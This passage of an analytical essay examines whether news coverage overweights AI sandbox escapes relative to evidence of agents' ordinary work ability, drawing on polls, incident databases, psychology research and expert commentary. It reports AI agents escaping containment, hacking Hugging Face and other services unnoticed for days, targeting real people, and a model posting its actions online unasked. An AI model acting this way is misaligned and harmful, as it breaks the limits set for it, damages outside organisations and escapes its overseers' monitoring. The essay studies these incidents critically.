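The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, because repeated attempts at one task often end the same way. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the study would need about 23 tasks in each group if the gap is 40 percentage points, like Opus 4.5's, and about 93 if it is 20. With three people timed on each task, the larger study would take roughly 3,900 hours of work, or about two working years. That is a lot of work, but realistic. According to a reply to the post on METR's suite, METR's researchers spent several years of combined work on an incomplete set of human times.

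The same reply suggests training AI judges to estimate how long tasks take, which would be much cheaper than timing people. The researchers would first have to check the judges' estimates against timed people in all four groups, because a judge that was accurate for software but not for security would itself produce a gap of the kind the study was meant to measure. A smaller study, with 25 tasks in each group, would need only about 1,050 hours of timed work and could do without AI judges.

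## Whether public attention overweights escapes

Most people will learn what AI agents can do from the news rather than from studies with matched tasks. If the news gives escapes too much weight, people may overestimate agents' abilities at all kinds of work. The charge that escapes are overweighted combines the claim that they get more attention than trials of ordinary work with the claim that they get more than their evidence warrants. Escapes could get far more attention and still deserve it, because an attack on a real company matters whatever it reveals about agents' other abilities.

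### How much attention escapes get

Nobody appears to have published a count of news stories, or a comparison of search interest, that covers both escapes and work trials. Counting entries in AI incident databases would be an unreliable substitute, because one incident can have several entries. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a monitor that gathers news of AI incidents automatically. In July 2026 it created at least four entries in about a week for the attack on Hugging Face, including OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026).

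Human editors choose the reports in another collection, the AI Incident Database (2026). It lists 12 reports of the Hugging Face attack and three in its entry on Claude Mythos Preview, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026). These totals don't measure coverage either. After its escape, the model posted details on public websites of what it had done, without being asked, and the Mythos Preview entry covers only those posts. The editors created the entry on 30 July, almost four months after Anthropic disclosed the events but soon after the Hugging Face attack made news.

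Neither database could show that work trials get less attention, because both record only harm and near misses. An agent that writes a bad research paper doesn't get an entry.

Pollsters often asked Americans and Britons about AI in 2026, but apparently not whether they had heard of an escape. Between 25 and 27 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, 63% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, Çelebi (2026) had reported 71% from an earlier YouGov poll. The questions may have differed, so concern may not have fallen, but the two figures give no sign that the attack increased it.

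By October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That put hacking at the top of a list of worries that included AI eliminating many jobs (65%) and human extinction (33%). Some of the 73% may have been thinking of criminals who use AI. In a September survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more people worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much the escapes contributed to either result.

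Even so, the July attack very likely got more attention than any work trial. Forlini (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that a video of two OpenAI employees describing the attack went viral in August, though she gives no audience figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also briefed federal lawmakers about the attack, which he would probably not have done for a failed research paper.

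Part of the interest was surely in the hacking, which would have made news even if people had done it. Researchers could separate that part from the rest by comparing coverage of the July attack with coverage of a human break-in of similar size. The April escape would be a better comparison with work trials than the July attack, because it involved no attack on an outside company.

### Three reports of the April escape

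Coverage can also mislead by leaving out facts. The April escape is less alarming than it first sounds because Anthropic had told Mythos Preview to escape and the model didn't reach its own weights. The table shows whether each of three April 2026 articles reported these facts. All three come from English-language technology sites and came up in a search for reports of the escape.

| Article | Reader learns of the instruction to escape | Reader learns that the model didn't reach its weights |
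|---|---|---|
| The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) | No | No |
| Landymore, in *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing* | Yes | No |
| Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) | Yes, after an opening that describes the internet access as unauthorised | No |

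The table shows that the omissions happened, but three articles from a search are not a fair sample of how the press as a whole covered the escape. Because of the omission in The Next Web's article, a reader would reasonably conclude that the model had decided to break out by itself. The article described the escape as something the model did in an "uncontrolled" environment and treated it as more consequential than the model's test results.

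Omitting the fact about the weights could also confuse readers. Landymore compared the escape with an older experiment in which a version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive in a simulation. He wrote that the older model, unlike Mythos Preview, couldn't accomplish the feat. He then specified that Mythos Preview had reached the internet, but someone reading quickly could easily think it had copied itself.

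All three articles also described Mythos Preview's wider hacking ability, and the AI Incident Database's editors noted that this was the main subject of the surrounding coverage. So the escape may have been mostly a memorable example in April's stories about that ability.

### What makes an escape memorable

The usual psychological explanation for overweighting dramatic events is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973). In one experiment, they played people recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People remembered more of the famous names, and 80 of the 99 who judged whether a list had more men or women wrongly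 chose the sex with the famous names.

Escapes, like famous names, are easier to remember than ordinary cases. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Someone who reads about the break-ins will remember none of the uneventful runs, and so may greatly overestimate how often agents escape.

News coverage also favors successful escapes over failed attempts. Suppose agents succeed in 100 of 1,000 escape attempts and 100 of 1,000 jobs. If journalists report only the successful escapes, while researchers publish the results of all the jobs, the public will hear about 900 failed jobs but no failed escapes. Agents would seem far better at escaping than at doing jobs, even though their success rates were identical.

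Attention may then produce more reports. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an observatory funded by AISI recorded over 300 cases in July in which AI systems escaped their users' control, lied, ignored instructions or acted harmfully. That was nearly double June's total. AI systems may have behaved worse in July, but users who had just read about Hugging Face may also have reported things they would previously have ignored.

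The availability heuristic explains only part of the alleged overweighting, because it concerns how people judge frequency. Someone could know how rare escapes are and still wrongly infer that a model able to escape could run a research project. That mistake is closer to the one Melanie Mitchell described, of treating success in one area as progress towards general intelligence.

A more general explanation is that escape stories are vivid. Psychologists call information vivid if it is concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the audience in time or place. An escape has an actor, a boundary and a moment when the actor crosses it. Landymore and Tech Newsday both repeated Anthropic's detail that the researcher was eating a sandwich in a park when the model's email arrived. A statement that the model succeeded in 84% of its escape attempts is better evidence of ability, but it gives readers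 no comparable scene to picture.

Readers can easily come to think of the AI in an escape story as a person. One commenter quoted in Briefly News' *OpenAI Agent 'Breaks Out of Sandbox' and Launches Cyber Attack* joked that the agent had become "self-aware and cheated on an exam". Ahmed (2026) asked in the headline of *‘Going rogue’* whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people.

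However, Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found that, in most of them, concrete language, pictures or video had little or no consistent effect on people's judgements. Case histories did tend to influence people more than statistics did, but this may be because people make poor use of statistics, not because case histories are vivid.

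Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more when different pieces of information compete for attention. In most of the experiments, people had to attend to whatever the researchers gave them. News readers choose what to read, so a vivid story about an escape could attract many more readers than a report of a success rate, even if it is no more persuasive to people who read both. Vividness therefore explains why escapes get more coverage better than it explains why people draw the wrong conclusion from them.

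A dramatic event doesn't always get public attention either. Fortune (2026) contrasted the viral resignation of an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, in September 2026 with earlier departures by much better-known people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton in 2023. The earlier departures were major news but didn't have quite the same effect. Coxon resigned after a summer of AI incidents, which may have made his warning seem more urgent.

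An escape can also make a larger argument easier to follow. In July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The most effective story moved from current problems such as jobs and privacy to the Hugging Face attack, and then to possible catastrophes. Focus groups can show that such a story is persuasive, but not whether the catastrophes are likely.

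### When the attention is justified

A small accident can deserve a large reaction if it reveals a danger people had underestimated, as Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He observed that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand how trains fail. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, yet it led to much stricter regulation and lasting public opposition. People took it as a signal that the technology was poorly understood and that worse accidents could follow.

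Slovic's account explains why people react strongly to an accident, but not whether they are right to. That depends on whether the accident reveals something new. The July attack revealed that a company could lose control of hundreds of agents and not notice for days. It revealed less about technical skill, because Mythos Preview had already escaped from test sandboxes in most of its attempts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, similarly called the escape an "impressive feat" but said it was within the known abilities of the strongest models, according to Briefly News.

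Even a rare escape can be an early warning of more, and companies can prepare for further escapes without knowing when agents will be able to run a research project.

An escape matters for security in any case. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes a "critical" threshold for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. A model reaches it if it can break into many well-defended systems without human help, even if it does other work badly. OpenAI found that its agents had breached four more services during the July incident. Forlini reports that the company used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate, which she estimates probably cost around $7 million.

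Publicity had practical benefits too. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs for break-ins, and the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* lists the stronger sandboxes and tighter internet limits OpenAI introduced. Some coverage also focused on the right subject. Fortune (2026) found that much of the commentary on the August reports concerned OpenAI's weak monitoring and its limits on outside investigators, rather than how clever the agents were.

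Britons seem to have blamed the company, too. When YouGov asked who was most responsible for incidents of this kind, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Some 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes. People can hold these views without believing that agents are good at ordinary jobs.

### How experts read the July attack

Experts drew very different lessons from the same events. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack, was among the most alarmed. To her, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier. She expected very rapid progress over the next six months and wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

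Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejected this reading in an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). In her view, OpenAI built agents to hack, gave them a hacking task in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. She argued that saying the agents "went rogue" makes them seem more powerful and OpenAI less responsible. A nuclear plant can also get out of control, she said, but nobody concludes that the plant is intelligent.

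The nuclear comparison shows why a serious accident isn't necessarily evidence of general ability. It describes what the agents did less well, because they spent days dividing up work and changing their approach when something failed, which a reactor doesn't do. Khlaaf replied that companies deliberately train agents to collaborate and that the messages may have imitated old hacking forums. Training and imitation could explain how the agents acquired the ability, but the agents would still have it.

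Khlaaf also said that OpenAI had given the agents an impossible task to see what would happen, but the benchmark's developers said the impossible tasks were there by accident. She based her claim that cybersecurity experts were the least alarmed on what she had seen on social media, not on a survey.

Other researchers can't check whether Cotra's estimate of 50% is too high, because there is no agreed scale for how far along the way to a takeover an event is. She also had the July attack in mind, which involved hundreds of cooperating agents. Her argument would be much weaker for a single escape that a developer had requested.

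The people closest to security practice held mixed views. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*) that people shouldn't get bogged down in the hype, but he also warned companies to prepare for persistent attacks by agents that don't need to sleep. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy" and that the potential for real incidents was now serious. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director and a former OpenAI board member, treated the attack as a policy problem and argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it had exposed a huge blind spot.

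Several policy groups spoke of warnings. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* told policymakers to treat the attack as a clear warning shot, and noted that Mythos Preview, by contrast, had escaped on instruction and hadn't gone on to hack anyone else. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. In one of them, AISI's cyber test, agents targeted real people without escaping. IST's concern was unauthorised action against real systems, which can happen without an escape and doesn't always follow one.

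### Dismissing a real capability

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an agent can't be dangerous if it fails at ordinary work. The best model scored 12% on GDPx's professional jobs, and only weeks later AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated network in every attempt. Someone who judged how dangerous agents were by their professional work would have badly underestimated the danger.

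Inferring that a model can do jobs because it can escape a sandbox works only if models that fail at jobs can rarely escape, and the evidence is clearly against that. Shea-Blymyer avoided this mistake when he warned of real security incidents but said in the same interview that AI systems could be "quite unreliable at completing tasks".

Other dismissals have nothing to do with autonomous work. In late July, Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected replies to his posts about the Hugging Face attack. Some called the attack a marketing stunt. Others said that a model without intentions was nothing to worry about, or that the agents had merely imitated hacker stories in their training data.

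The marketing theory is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI's role was public. A company can still exaggerate a real event, and Landymore suggested in April that Anthropic might have done so. But Epoch AI later found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks, so the model's hacking ability was probably not mainly hype. The arguments about intention and training data concern why the agents attacked, which made little difference to Hugging Face.

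The Platformer column was right to reject these dismissals, but it ended by predicting that a model able to escape its sandbox would soon be able to do a lot more. The attack was good evidence that agents could do more hacking. Extending the prediction to ordinary work would require evidence from trials of that work, and the column didn't discuss any.
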